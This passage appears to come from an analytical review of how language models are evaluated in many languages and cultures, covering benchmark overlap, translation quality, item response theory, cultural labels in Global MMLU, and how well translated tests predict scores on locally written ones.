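Humanities tests thus overlap less with each other than tests from different categories usually do, and the same is true of world-knowledge tests. The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. If tests from different categories overlapped at 0.2 on average, world-knowledge tests would overlap with each other at about 0.17 and humanities tests at about 0.11. The paper's discussion also lists language among the categories with low internal overlap, but its difference of −10% (p = 0.15) could easily be chance.

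The study's November 2025 abstract includes the claim that "multilingual and cultural benchmarks exhibit less similarity, even compared to cross-task overlap". The later ICLR abstract replaces "multilingual and cultural" with "humanity- and culture-oriented", which is closer to the results because the table has no multilingual category.

Cultural tests are connected to tests of other abilities. Wu and colleagues describe a cluster of connected abilities made up of logic, instruction following, language, mathematics and world modelling, and they call the world-modelling tests "largely cultural". Yet these tests are not connected to one another. One explanation is that the label groups tests with little in common. For example, a calendar problem may depend on arithmetic and a question about blame on careful reading, so each would be linked to a different subject but not to the other.

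A separate cultural ability should produce high overlap among cultural tests. The low overlap the study found therefore suggests, at first sight, that these tests measure scattered local facts or noise. The strength of this evidence depends on which tests are in the cultural group.

### The tests behind the finding

None of the 89 tests is a general benchmark translated into another language, and none has its questions written in a language other than English. Nearly all are parts of two English collections, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The others are MBPP, the instruction-following test IFEval and AbsenceBench, which tests whether a model notices that something is missing from a text. (The entries in the paper's list add up to slightly more than 89. They include four that appear to be averages of MMLU subjects, such as "stem" and "humanities".)

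The closest thing to a multilingual test is salient translation error detection, a task in BIG-Bench Hard. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the only multilingual task in that collection. The model sees a German sentence with a faulty English translation and must choose the kind of error, such as a wrong number, a lost negation or a changed name. IFEval also has some prompts that require a reply in a particular language. With only one multilingual task, the overlap study could not have measured how much multilingual tests overlap with one another. Its discussion section attributes low overlap partly to "processing across multiple linguistic dimensions", but the language category consists of English tasks on grammar, sarcasm and ambiguous pronouns, plus, it seems, the German one.

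The cultural group is not much better suited to the purpose. Wu and colleagues define world knowledge as cultural and general knowledge, including common practices and presuppositions "(mostly) in Western society". Their examples are sports understanding, movie recommendation and date understanding. In the sports test, a model judges whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, so it has to know that a footballer would not catch a pass in an American football game. In the film test, it chooses which of four films is most similar to a list of others. In the date test, it might be told that today is Christmas Eve 1937 and have to give the date ten days earlier in the American format, which is mostly arithmetic. Judging from the order of the paper's list, the group also includes causal judgement, which covers how people assign causes and blame, and ruin names, which covers humorous misspellings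 of band and film names.

If those five tests are the whole group, the figure of −17% rests on ten pairs. Unlike SwedishFacts, none of the five was designed to test knowledge of a particular community. Their cultural content is mostly American popular culture, and no two cover different parts of the world. The low overlap between the film test and the date test therefore doesn't show whether a quiz on Korean snacks would overlap with one on Swedish snacks.

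The humanities category is larger, but its low overlap may have little to do with culture. MMLU's humanities category has 13 subjects, including prehistory, American law, philosophy and world religions. Wu and colleagues label two others, formal logic and logical fallacies, as logic in their comparison of functions. A model trained on many court decisions may still do poorly on prehistory. The questions also differ in form, since the school history questions include long passages from historical sources, while the "moral scenarios" questions ask for judgments of two short stories at once, by ordinary American moral standards. Wu and colleagues attribute the low overlap in the humanities and world-knowledge groups to their "diverse cultural contexts", but they did not test this against the simpler explanation that the subjects differ.

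### An English corpus

The corpus is mostly English, which would be a problem even if the list contained real multilingual tests. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024, *RedPajama*) built it to reproduce the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model. English web pages make up about 87% of its 1.2 trillion tokens. Wikipedia, which the LLaMA recipe included in 20 languages, makes up 2%. Their comparison of open datasets marks this version of RedPajama as not multilingual, and Together AI's *RedPajama-Data-v2* describes it as English.

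The billion-token extract that Wu and colleagues used is probably Together AI's *RedPajama-Data-1T-Sample*, a public download labelled as English. Wikipedia makes up 119 megabytes of its 5.4 gigabytes, also about 2%, so very few candidate words for any signature can have come from Swedish or Korean text.

On a test written in Swedish, scores would depend heavily on how well each model reads Swedish, but the signature would have to predict them almost entirely from English words. Some of those words might help indirectly, because developers who include a lot of Swedish in their training data may also make other choices that affect their models' perplexities on English text. The method is better suited to a cultural test in English, since English web pages contain many facts about other countries. Even then, the corpus would cover few of the customs that people write about only in their own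 language or hardly write about at all.

Wu and colleagues argue that the choice of corpus matters little, because developers train most language models on similar mixtures of web text and code. To check, they repeated the analysis of BIG-Bench Hard with another corpus, Dolma, and got nearly the same pattern of overlaps, with a correlation of 0.895 between the two sets. But Weber and colleagues mark Dolma, like the first corpus, as not multilingual, and the two corpora share some sources. The check therefore shows that one large English collection can replace another, but not that either would reveal differences between models in Swedish or Korean.

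### Thirty-two models and millions of words

A regression with 31 words and a constant can reproduce any 32 scores exactly, even random ones, and the typical signature has about 30 words. The Akaike criterion does little to prevent such chance fits. If all 338,000 candidates were independent random noise, the best of them would typically remove about half of the squared error, far more than the 6% the criterion requires. Real candidates resemble one another, which makes chance fits less extreme, but a signature's good fit to the 32 models is still almost no evidence that its words are meaningful.

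Wu and colleagues defend the screening stage with a mathematical result called sure independence screening. According to this result, under certain conditions, a filter like theirs keeps the truly informative variables with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. This guarantees little for a sample of only 32 models. It also doesn't guarantee that the second stage will pick the right 30 words from those that remain.

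Better evidence comes from predictions for models left out of the fit. On the 27 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, signatures predicted a left-out model's score with an average error of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 18.1 for guessing the average of the other models. If the team chose the words using all 32 models and left one out only when fitting the coefficients, the 7.6-point error would be too low. A stricter test on two models that had played no part in choosing the words, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-rw-7b, gave errors of 6.8 and 7.2 points.

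Perplexity on ordinary text evidently predicts benchmark scores, but this doesn't show that each signature is specific to its benchmark. When models differ in ability as much as GPT-2 and Gemma 3 do, even a rough measure of general ability would easily predict their scores better than guessing the average.

Wu and colleagues tested whether signatures are specific to their tasks by using the words chosen for one task to predict scores on another. The average error was 22.3 points, worse than guessing the average score, compared with 2.1 points when they used a task's own signature. They conclude that signatures contain information specific to each task. But the 2.1 appears to be the error on the same models they used to choose and fit the words, so it was bound to be small. The 22.3 may largely reflect overfitting, because a regression with about 30 words and 32 models can produce wild predictions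 even when some of the words are informative. Scores on different tasks are highly correlated, so words that forecast one task should forecast another at least somewhat better than guessing the average.

Increasing the corpus from 100 million tokens to a billion hardly changed the pattern of overlaps (a correlation of 0.998), and ten billion tokens made no further difference. The method of choosing words mattered more. Replacing forward selection with two other standard methods, Lasso and Elastic Net, produced overlaps between MMLU subjects that correlated with the original ones at about 0.76, compared with 0.33 for 50 random words from the screened set. The general pattern holds across these methods, but the overlap of any particular pair of tests may shift noticeably.

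None of these checks recalculates the overlaps with a different set of models, although the models are the study's smallest sample. For a single pair of tests, an overlap of 0.21 across 32 models is compatible with a true value from about −0.15 to 0.52. Averaging over many pairs narrows this range less than one might expect, because every pair uses the same models. Several of the 32 are also close relatives, including three versions of GPT-2, three of Pythia and four of Qwen3. The p-values for the categories appear to come from resampling pairs of tests, which treats the models as fixed. They suggest that humanities tests overlap less for these 32 models, but not that the same would hold for 32 others, let alone for the far larger systems of 2026.

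## The same questions translated into many languages

The overlap study included no translated benchmarks, so it can't show whether MMLU in Swahili measures anything that MMLU in English misses. Comparing a model's answers to the same questions in both languages isolates the effect of the model's ability in Swahili, unless the translation contains errors. The Swahili score alone is harder to interpret because it also reflects questions the model would get wrong in any language.

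### What models get wrong

In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) sorted a model's wrong answers by hand to find out which kind of error was most common. They used the "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. On MT-AIME24, a set of machine-translated problems from a hard American mathematics contest, every error in French, Russian and Thai was a failure of reasoning on a question the model had understood. On INCLUDE, whose questions are written locally rather than translated, more than 96% of the errors in Bengali and Chinese were gaps in factual knowledge. In four other models, misunderstood questions rarely accounted for more than 25% of the errors on MT-AIME24 or 10% on INCLUDE.

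Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks measure mathematics and factual recall rather than skill in many languages. They also compared Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without thinking. The ranking of these six configurations on MT-AIME24 correlated at 0.94 with their ranking on a later edition of the contest in English. Their ranking on INCLUDE correlated at 0.83 with their ranking on MMLU-Pro, an English benchmark based on MMLU but harder.

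The error counts are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. A year's contest has only 30 problems, so "every error" may mean a handful. An error can also look like bad logic and still be due to language. If a model solves 24 of the 30 problems in English but only 20 of the same problems in Thai, then unless the difference is due to chance, the Thai wording caused the extra failures, even if each failed solution contains only an algebra slip. Errors that look like missing knowledge can also be due to language. When Gemma 3 answered a SwedishFacts question correctly in one language, it gave a wrong answer in the other about a third of the time, and someone who read only the wrong answers would call them gaps in knowledge.

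Most of the models wrote their reasoning in English whatever the language of the question. On INCLUDE, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B usually answered in the language of the question, but 91–99% of its reasoning was in English. Skorobogat and colleagues infer that the failures of logic and knowledge happen in English and are therefore weak evidence about other languages. Among the exceptions, MiMo-V2-Flash reasoned in the language of the question between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the language. The paper's appendix also lists Qwen3-235B, the model whose errors the team classified, as reasoning in the language of the question 100% of the time on INCLUDE. If that figure is right, its factual errors on INCLUDE did not happen in English.

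The argument works better for the translated mathematics test, where Qwen3-235B did reason mainly in English. Because the answers are numbers, the model needed the other language for little more than reading the questions.

### Round-trip translation

As an alternative, Skorobogat and colleagues propose testing language skill directly. A model translates an English text into another language and back, so a judge only has to compare two English texts and needs no reference translation.

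The Lost in Translation benchmark has a model translate 200 texts through eight chains of four languages each. One chain runs from English through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic and back to English. The texts include scientific abstracts, passages that depend on implication or politeness, and slang. Another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, grades the results, deducting 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text needs a score of at least 80 to pass, so a single critical error fails it. The table gives the percentage of texts that passed, with the chains grouped by how much text exists in their languages.

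| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B (no thinking) | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| GLM-5 (thinking) | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 80.0 | 61.0 | 1.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash was the only proprietary model in the comparison, so the results don't show how well the strongest commercial systems of late 2026 would do. A failure also can't be traced to one language. The South American chain, for example, goes through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani, and presumably most of the damage occurs in Quechua and Guarani.

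Thinking raised GLM-5's overall pass rate from 52% to 68% but lowered those of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemma 4 by about a percentage point each.

The main evidence for the new test is its agreement with LMArena, a site where users compare models' answers and vote for the better one. For the same six configurations, the team ran simple round trips into seven widely used languages. The results correlated at 0.94 with user ratings, compared with −0.09 for MT-AIME24 and −0.26 for INCLUDE. But with only six data points, a correlation of −0.26 is compatible with a true value from about −0.9 to 0.7, and the six configurations are three models in two versions each. None of the seven languages is low-resource, and the test separates models most sharply in low-resource languages.

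Issaka and colleagues found high correlations between translation quality and benchmark scores. Their finding is compatible with these results because they compared languages within one model, not different models.

An old objection to round trips is that awkward wording in the intermediate translation may disappear when the text is translated back into English. Skorobogat and colleagues therefore built 60 further texts around idioms, ambiguous words and similar difficulties. The models' ranking on these texts correlated at 0.95 with their ranking on the main test. But both tests use round trips, so a flaw in the method could affect both equally. The method also doesn't test knowledge of the places where the other languages are spoken, because every text starts and ends in English.

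### Item response theory

A more systematic approach is to give the same questions to many models and check whether each question behaves the same way in every language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, did this with two translated benchmarks. They ran 102 models on MGSM, which has 250 grade-school mathematics problems, in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU, a translated and annotated version of MMLU, in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

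Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the properties of questions and test-takers together. The one-parameter model gives the probability that model i answers question j correctly as

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73%.

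The two-parameter model adds a discrimination value, a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\bigl(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\bigr)$$

A model one unit above the difficulty now has an 88% chance if a is 2 but only 62% if a is 0.5. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for lucky guesses:

$$P_{ij} = c_j + (1 - c_j)\,\sigma\bigl(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\bigr)$$

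With a = 1, a model one unit below a question's difficulty would have a 27% chance of answering correctly without guessing. If c is 0.25, as one might expect with four options, the chance rises to 45%.

Dhar and colleagues fitted these models separately in each language, and for Global MMLU separately in each of six subject areas. They then ranked the questions by each property and measured the agreement between languages with Kendall's W, a single figure for any number of rankings that equals 1 when they are identical. The table shows W for difficulty in the one-parameter model, discrimination in the two-parameter model and guessing in the three-parameter model.

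| Property of the question | MGSM | Global MMLU, range over subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.54 | 0.51–0.66 |
| Discrimination | 0.19 | 0.13–0.32 |
| Guessing | 0.41 | 0.37–0.55 |

W is easy to misread because unrelated rankings don't produce a value of 0. With m languages, their average value is 1/m, which is 0.09 for 11 languages and 0.14 for seven. A simple formula converts W into the average Spearman correlation between two languages:

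$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

For difficulty, the correlation is about 0.5 on both benchmarks, so a question that is hard in English is likely to be hard in Thai too, but there are many exceptions. For discrimination, the correlation averages only 0.10 on MGSM, and the lowest value on Global MMLU, 0.13, is no better than chance.

Noise doesn't explain the low figure for discrimination. When Dhar and colleagues split the models in half and estimated discrimination separately in each half, the two sets of estimates agreed at about 0.61 within a language. A plausible explanation is that the same question tests different abilities in different languages. For example, a word problem in English may separate models that can do the arithmetic from those that can't, while its Telugu translation may mainly separate models that can read Telugu from those that can't.

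Question difficulty is more similar between related languages. On MGSM, its correlation is 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. To check whether this similarity inflated the overall agreement, Dhar and colleagues removed all the Indo-European languages. W rose slightly, from 0.544 to 0.560 on MGSM and from 0.592 to 0.606 on Global MMLU, and they concluded that there was no inflation. But W's chance level also rises when fewer languages remain. When W is converted to an average correlation between languages, that correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.45 on MGSM and from 0.52 to 0.41 on Global MMLU, so similar languages did contribute to the agreement.

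Questions in science and medicine kept their order of difficulty better than other questions did, with a W of 0.65 compared with 0.56 for the rest. Dhar and colleagues attribute this to well-defined reasoning and unambiguous facts, which they expect to survive translation better than knowledge tied to a particular culture.

### Questions that become harder or easier in translation

A moderate correlation could mean that most questions shift a little in difficulty or that some shift a lot. To find out which, Dhar and colleagues compared each question's difficulty in each translation with its difficulty in English. They first used the quarter of questions with the most stable ranks to put the two languages on a common scale, which removes the effect of one language being harder overall. They then tested whether each remaining question still differed significantly in difficulty from its English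 version. Psychologists call such a difference differential item functioning.

On average, 48% of the tested MGSM questions and 32% of the Global MMLU questions had shifted. The share on Global MMLU ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. The chance of a correct answer to a flagged question changed by roughly 38 percentage points.

Dhar and colleagues attribute the instability to particular questions, which developers could retranslate or remove, rather than to whole languages. That is practical for Spanish, but in Swahili, where more than two thirds of the questions shifted, it would mean reworking most of the test. The team didn't check the translations of the flagged questions, so a shift might not be a translator's mistake. A question on American law might become harder in Swahili because models learned American law from English text.

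This analysis complicates the contrast between science and other subjects, because STEM questions had the largest share of significant shifts (45%) and humanities questions the smallest (24%). The contrast and this result can both hold if STEM questions vary more in difficulty, since a shift of a given size then changes their order less. The contrast therefore doesn't show that science questions translate better.

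Shifts in individual questions matter less for comparisons between models, because a total score averages over many questions. Dhar and colleagues used the one-parameter results in one language to pick half the questions, then checked how well those questions ranked models in another language. For models left out of the fitting, the median correlation with the full test's ranking was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. The Global MMLU figure fell to 0.78 when they also used discrimination to choose the questions.

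### The cultural labels in Global MMLU

Translating a question doesn't change its cultural content. MMLU has questions on American history, accounting and law, and these are still about the United States when translated into Swahili. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how common such questions are and whether they affect the ranking of models. Their benchmark contains all of MMLU in 42 languages, including English.

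About 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each of the 57 subjects, and at least three people reviewed each question. They tagged questions that required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect to answer correctly. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators chose the same tag. This produced 792 sensitive questions, the 28% that Vintar and colleagues cite, and 2,058 agnostic ones. Singh and colleagues then applied the English labels to the same questions in every other language.

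The sensitive questions are mostly about the United States. Of those with a single regional tag, 64.5% concern North America and 20.4% Europe. Of those with a single cultural tag, 86.5% concern Western culture, 4% South Asian culture and 1.1% African culture. Within the Western group, 73.9% of the questions tied to a single country require knowledge of the United States. A high score on the sensitive questions in Hindi therefore indicates knowledge of the United States more than of India.

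The labels also largely separate the humanities from science. Humanities questions make up 56% of the sensitive set and 10% of the agnostic set, while STEM questions make up 3% of the sensitive set and 45% of the agnostic set. This is probably why models scored higher on the sensitive questions. Large open models, for example, scored 66.8% on the sensitive questions and 61.6% on the agnostic ones. In a smaller version of the benchmark with 200 questions of each kind, the sensitive ones were harder.

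### Whether the labels change the ranking

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on each set of questions and compared these rankings with the ranking on all 2,850. An average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the agnostic questions, by a total of 3.7 places, compared with 5.7 models and 7.3 places on the sensitive questions. They conclude that translated MMLU distorts rankings and recommend reporting the two sets separately.

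The comparison favours the agnostic set, which makes up 72% of the questions in the full sample, so its ranking is bound to resemble the full one. The sensitive set is smaller, so its ranking is noisier. Its subjects also differ so much from the agnostic set's that a model could rise in its ranking by being better at history than at mathematics, with no special grasp of culture.

In October 2026, Thellmann and colleagues appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested 29 models on MMLU translated into Nordic and Baltic languages, using the same labels. They describe the rankings on sensitive and agnostic questions as "highly stable across languages", with a Kendall correlation of 0.91 to 0.94. The correlation is probably between the rankings on the two kinds of question within each language, but it could also be between the rankings in different languages on each kind of question.

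The two studies are compatible even on the first reading. Fourteen models make 91 pairs. When two neighbours in a ranking swap, each moves one place but only one pair is reversed, so a total movement of 7.3 places corresponds to between about 4 and 7 reversed pairs, or a Kendall correlation of 0.84 to 0.92. (The agreement between the two sets themselves would be somewhat lower, because the full sample contains both.) Twenty-nine models make 406 pairs, so a correlation of 0.91 to 0.94 still leaves 12 to 18 pairs in a different order. Both studies found rankings that mostly agree, with some changes among models of similar strength. Thellmann and colleagues also included models from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters, which makes high agreement easier to obtain.

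A few swaps can matter to someone choosing between two similar models, but they are poor evidence that the sensitive questions measure a separate ability. The overall agreement fits a general factor well. This conclusion may not hold for other cultural benchmarks. A great deal of training text covers American history and law, so a strong model will probably know them, but it may know less about Korean customs.

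### Translation errors

A faulty translation makes a question unfair to every model. Suppose 6% of a test's questions are so badly translated that models can only guess among four options. Molavi and colleagues set aside about this share of their Swedish medical questions. A model that would otherwise score 80% then gets 76.7%, and one that would score 60% gets 57.9%. The models keep their order, but each appears 2 or 3 points worse in that language than it is. Such errors therefore distort comparisons between languages more than comparisons between models.

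Many developers now have people correct machine translations. Singh and colleagues used Google Translate, and their reviewers edited 36.9% of the samples they checked. This figure isn't an error rate, because many edits may only have improved the style, and paid professionals edited about twice as large a share as volunteers did. *BenchMAX* also uses corrected translations. Thellmann and colleagues conclude from earlier work that such correction reduces the effects of translation but doesn't remove them. Finished translations can also be checked automatically. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) does this for the suite that supplied four of the five translated tests in the Nordic and Baltic study.

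Better translations don't always raise scores. Singh and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the sensitive questions in three languages. Models generally did better on the human versions in French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did considerably better on the machine versions in Yoruba. The researchers suspect that these two models learned their Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. Machine translations may also stay closer to the English wording, making the original question easier to guess. In either case, a machine-translated test would overstate how well the models understand Yoruba as people write it.

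## Translated tests compared with locally written ones

A developer who has models' scores on an Estonian translation of MMLU may want to know how the same models would do on Estonian school exams. If the translated test predicts those results well, there is little reason to pay for a local one, and the two probably measure much the same thing. Thellmann and colleagues use the term "proxy validity" for the extent to which one test's scores can stand in for another's.

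### Seven pairs of tests

They gave 29 models MMLU questions that DeepL had translated into five Nordic and Baltic languages, about 2,800 in each. They then compared the scores with those on seven locally written tests: Skolprov, SwedishFacts, Estonian school exams, the Danish citizenship and residence tests, quizzes from the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK, and the Estonian and Lithuanian parts of the exam collection *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024). The last column of the table gives Kendall's correlation between the two rankings of the models, with its 95% range.

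| Local test | Questions | Culturally sensitive | Agreement with translated MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 545 | 14% | 0.89 (0.78–0.96) |
| School exams (Estonian) | 1,614 | 45% | 0.88 (0.78–0.96) |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 534 | 69% | 0.87 (0.79–0.93) |
| NRK quizzes (Norwegian) | 3,600 | 86% | 0.85 (0.76–0.92) |
| Citizenship and residence tests (Danish) | 668 | 95% | 0.82 (0.73–0.90) |
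| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 224 | 17% | 0.72 (0.58–0.83) |
| SwedishFacts (Swedish) | 1,292 | 98% | 0.51 (0.25–0.74) |

Translated MMLU and Skolprov have a correlation of 0.89, which means they put only about 22 of the 406 pairs of models in opposite orders. Translated MMLU and SwedishFacts put about 100 pairs in opposite orders.

The models ranged from 360 million to 123 billion parameters, so some agreement between the translated and local tests was almost guaranteed. On Skolprov and the Lithuanian exams, the top five models were the same as on translated MMLU. But only one model was in the top three on both the local test and translated MMLU, the smallest overlap possible when the top fives match. Translated MMLU identified the strong models but was a poor guide to which of them were best. The study included no leading proprietary systems, so it can't show how well translated tests separate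 those.

### What the translated score adds

High agreement may reflect only general strength. To see whether translated MMLU carries more specific information, Thellmann and colleagues fitted two regressions for each pair of tests. The first predicts a model's local score from its size s (the logarithm of its number of parameters) and its reading score b on Belebele in the same language. The second also uses the translated MMLU score x:

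$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 b \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 b + \beta_3 x$$

Statisticians call such regressions nested, because the second contains everything in the first. The quality of each prediction is its R-squared, the share of the variance in local scores that it explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

The added R-squared is the increase in explained variance when the translated score is added to size and reading score. On Skolprov, the explained variance rises from 85.6% to 98.4%, so the added R-squared is 0.128.

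Even a column of random numbers would raise R-squared a little, so the increase needs a significance test. With 29 models and four fitted coefficients, the test statistic is

$$F = \frac{\text{added } R^2}{(1 - R^2_{\text{second}})/(29 - 4)}$$

and it has to exceed about 4.2 to be significant at the 5% level. It is about 200 for Skolprov and 1.4 for SwedishFacts.

The researchers called a pairing robust if it passed two further checks. The 95% range for the translated score's coefficient had to exclude zero when they drew new samples of models at random from the 29. The coefficient also had to stay positive and significant when they left out each of the 17 model families in turn. A pairing that passed the F test but failed one of these checks was marginal. A pairing was null if it failed the F test and its range included zero.

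| Local test | R-squared from size and reading | Added R-squared | Share of the remaining variance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 0.856 | 0.128 | 89% | robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 0.890 | 0.076 | 69% | robust |
| NRK quizzes | 0.934 | 0.041 | 62% | robust |
| School exams (Estonian) | 0.954 | 0.024 | 53% | robust |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 0.818 | 0.059 | 32% | marginal |
| Citizenship and residence tests (Danish) | 0.951 | 0.009 | 18% | marginal |
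| SwedishFacts | 0.353 | 0.035 | 5% | null |

The added R-squared is hard to compare between tests because it can't exceed the variance the first regression left unexplained. The fourth column corrects for this by squaring the study's partial correlations, which measure how closely the two scores agree when size and reading skill are held constant. For example, the added R-squared is smaller for the Estonian school exams than for SwedishFacts, but the translated score explains about half of the remaining variance on the exams and almost none on SwedishFacts.

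Thellmann and colleagues conclude that translated tests predict scores on a local test best when it covers similar subjects to MMLU, and less well as its content becomes more local. They count the Danish tests as evidence. However, model size and reading skill alone explain 95% of the variance in the Danish scores, which leaves little for the translated score to explain. A test on Danish institutions can't measure much of a separate ability if general measures predict its scores this well.

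Model size is also only a rough measure of general strength, since a recent model with 8 billion parameters may beat an older one with 70 billion. The translated score could therefore be adding some information about general strength that model size doesn't capture. To check this, the researchers added each model's score on the English version of the same MMLU questions to both regressions. For Skolprov, adding the English score raised the R-squared of the first regression only from 0.856 to 0.882, and adding the score on the Swedish translation then raised it to 0.987. Six of the seven pairings stayed significant. SwedishFacts remained just short of significance (p = 0.092), although the range for its coefficient was now entirely above zero.

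This is some of the best evidence that a translated benchmark measures something its English original does not, presumably how much of its knowledge a model can use in Swedish. A reading test such as Belebele may be too easy to reveal this.

### Cultural content or answer format

Scores on a local test can be predictable even when most of its questions are cultural. Translated MMLU predicts the NRK scores well, although 86% of the NRK questions are culturally sensitive. The agreement was slightly higher on these questions (0.88) than on the others (0.82), but there were six times as many of them, which makes the ranking of models less noisy. The 0.88 is the agreement with only the culturally sensitive MMLU questions, which are mostly about the United States, so models that know more about America also tend to know more about Norway.

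Among the multiple-choice tests, agreement falls only slightly as the share of sensitive questions rises, from 0.89 at 14% to 0.82 at 95%. The Estonian part of INCLUDE is an exception, perhaps because it has only 224 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. SwedishFacts has only a slightly higher share of sensitive questions than the Danish tests, but its agreement is 0.31 lower. Its questions may be about more obscure facts, such as the careers of radio guests, whereas a citizenship test covers material that many sources explain. It is also the only one of the seven tests with open-ended answers.

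The first regression suggests that format matters. Model size and reading skill explain only 35% of the variance in SwedishFacts scores, compared with at least 82% on the other tests, so translated MMLU isn't the only general measure that predicts SwedishFacts scores badly. Yet Kunz found that these scores rise consistently with model size. For instance, the larger Gemma model answered correctly that the jazz singer Svante Thuresson started out as a drummer, while the small one answered with the saxophone. If scores mostly reflected how many such facts a model had stored, size should have predicted them better. The weak prediction could come from differences in how much Swedish text the models were trained on or in how they phrase their replies. Kunz's scoring rule looks for the correct answer anywhere in the reply, which favours models that write a lot.

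The null result also doesn't rule out a moderate link. With model size and reading skill held constant, SwedishFacts and translated MMLU correlate at 0.23, but with only 29 models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.56. The upper end is close to the estimate for the Estonian part of INCLUDE.

### Local and translated questions in the same format

Separating the effect of local content from that of format requires local and translated questions that call for the same kind of answer. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) provide such questions for 31 languages in *MultiLoKo*. For each language, they took passages from the most visited Wikipedia pages and had annotators discard subjects famous worldwide. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions with short answers. Two other people answered each question, and the team dropped it if either disputed the stored answer or found the question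 ambiguous. Translators put the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions from those languages into English. One can then compare a model's Swedish answers to questions from Swedish pages with its Swedish answers to questions from English pages.

The researchers tested 11 models on half of the questions, counting an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a stored one. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with an average of 34.4%. The models' average scores put them in the same order on local questions as on translated ones. This shows that swapping one country's facts for another's need not change the ranking when the format stays the same. It doesn't show that MMLU would give the same ranking, because both sets of questions are open-ended and concern particular places.

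Open-ended scoring, by contrast, can change the ranking of models considerably. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B averaged 19.7%, while the version trained further to follow instructions averaged 2.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions because its replies didn't fit the required form. Hupkes and Bogoychev attribute chat models' low scores partly to refusals and failures to follow the answer instructions. The further training is unlikely to have erased most of what Qwen knew, so much of the difference probably comes from the form of the replies. SwedishFacts has a more lenient scoring rule, but a similar effect could have weakened its agreement with translated MMLU.

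Comparisons between languages depend much more on where the questions come from. Depending on the language, GPT-4o scored anywhere from 22 points lower to 14 points higher on local questions than on translated ones. The paper defines this difference with opposite signs in two places, but only local minus translated fits the unchanged ranking it reports. The rankings of languages by average score on the two sets had a correlation of 0.78. A developer who wanted to improve a model's weakest languages might therefore choose different languages depending on the test.

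The local scores may not be the right guide, because the questions for some languages may be easier. Tagalog had the second-highest average, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions were less complex. Translating the local questions into English helps separate their difficulty from the models' skill in each language. Bengali rose from 26th place to 4th when models answered its questions in English, so the questions were comparatively easy, and the low original rank was probably due to the models' weak Bengali.

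In most languages, models showed the opposite effect, scoring higher when they answered local questions in the local language. The advantage averaged 6.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Of the questions that Gemini answered correctly in at least one language, it answered 46% correctly in both. If a model is equally accurate in both languages, a 46% overlap means that when it is right in one, it is also right in the other about 63% of the time, close to the 68% for SwedishFacts.

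Human and machine translations of the same questions ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97 and three swaps between adjacent models. Machine translation lowered every model's average score by a relative 2% to 34%.

### Regional exams

Romanou and colleagues built INCLUDE from 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages. The questions come from school and university exams, professional certification exams and licensing tests, such as driving tests, in 52 countries. About 60% were newly collected, and native speakers checked them against the original documents. The rest came from existing datasets. The researchers judged 34.4% of the questions to need no regional knowledge, but they labelled whole exams rather than single questions.

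GPT-4o answered about 77% of a sample of 22,635 questions correctly. Comparing its scores on regional and other questions is a poor test of its local knowledge, because subjects differ in difficulty. Mathematics and chemistry, which need no regional knowledge, were among its worst subjects. History allows a fairer comparison, since many countries have exams on both their own history and world history. GPT-4o did better on the world history exams in every language that had both kinds, except Telugu. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of cultural knowledge. An exam on Armenian history may also require finer detail than one on world history, which would make it harder even for a model trained on equal amounts of text about both.

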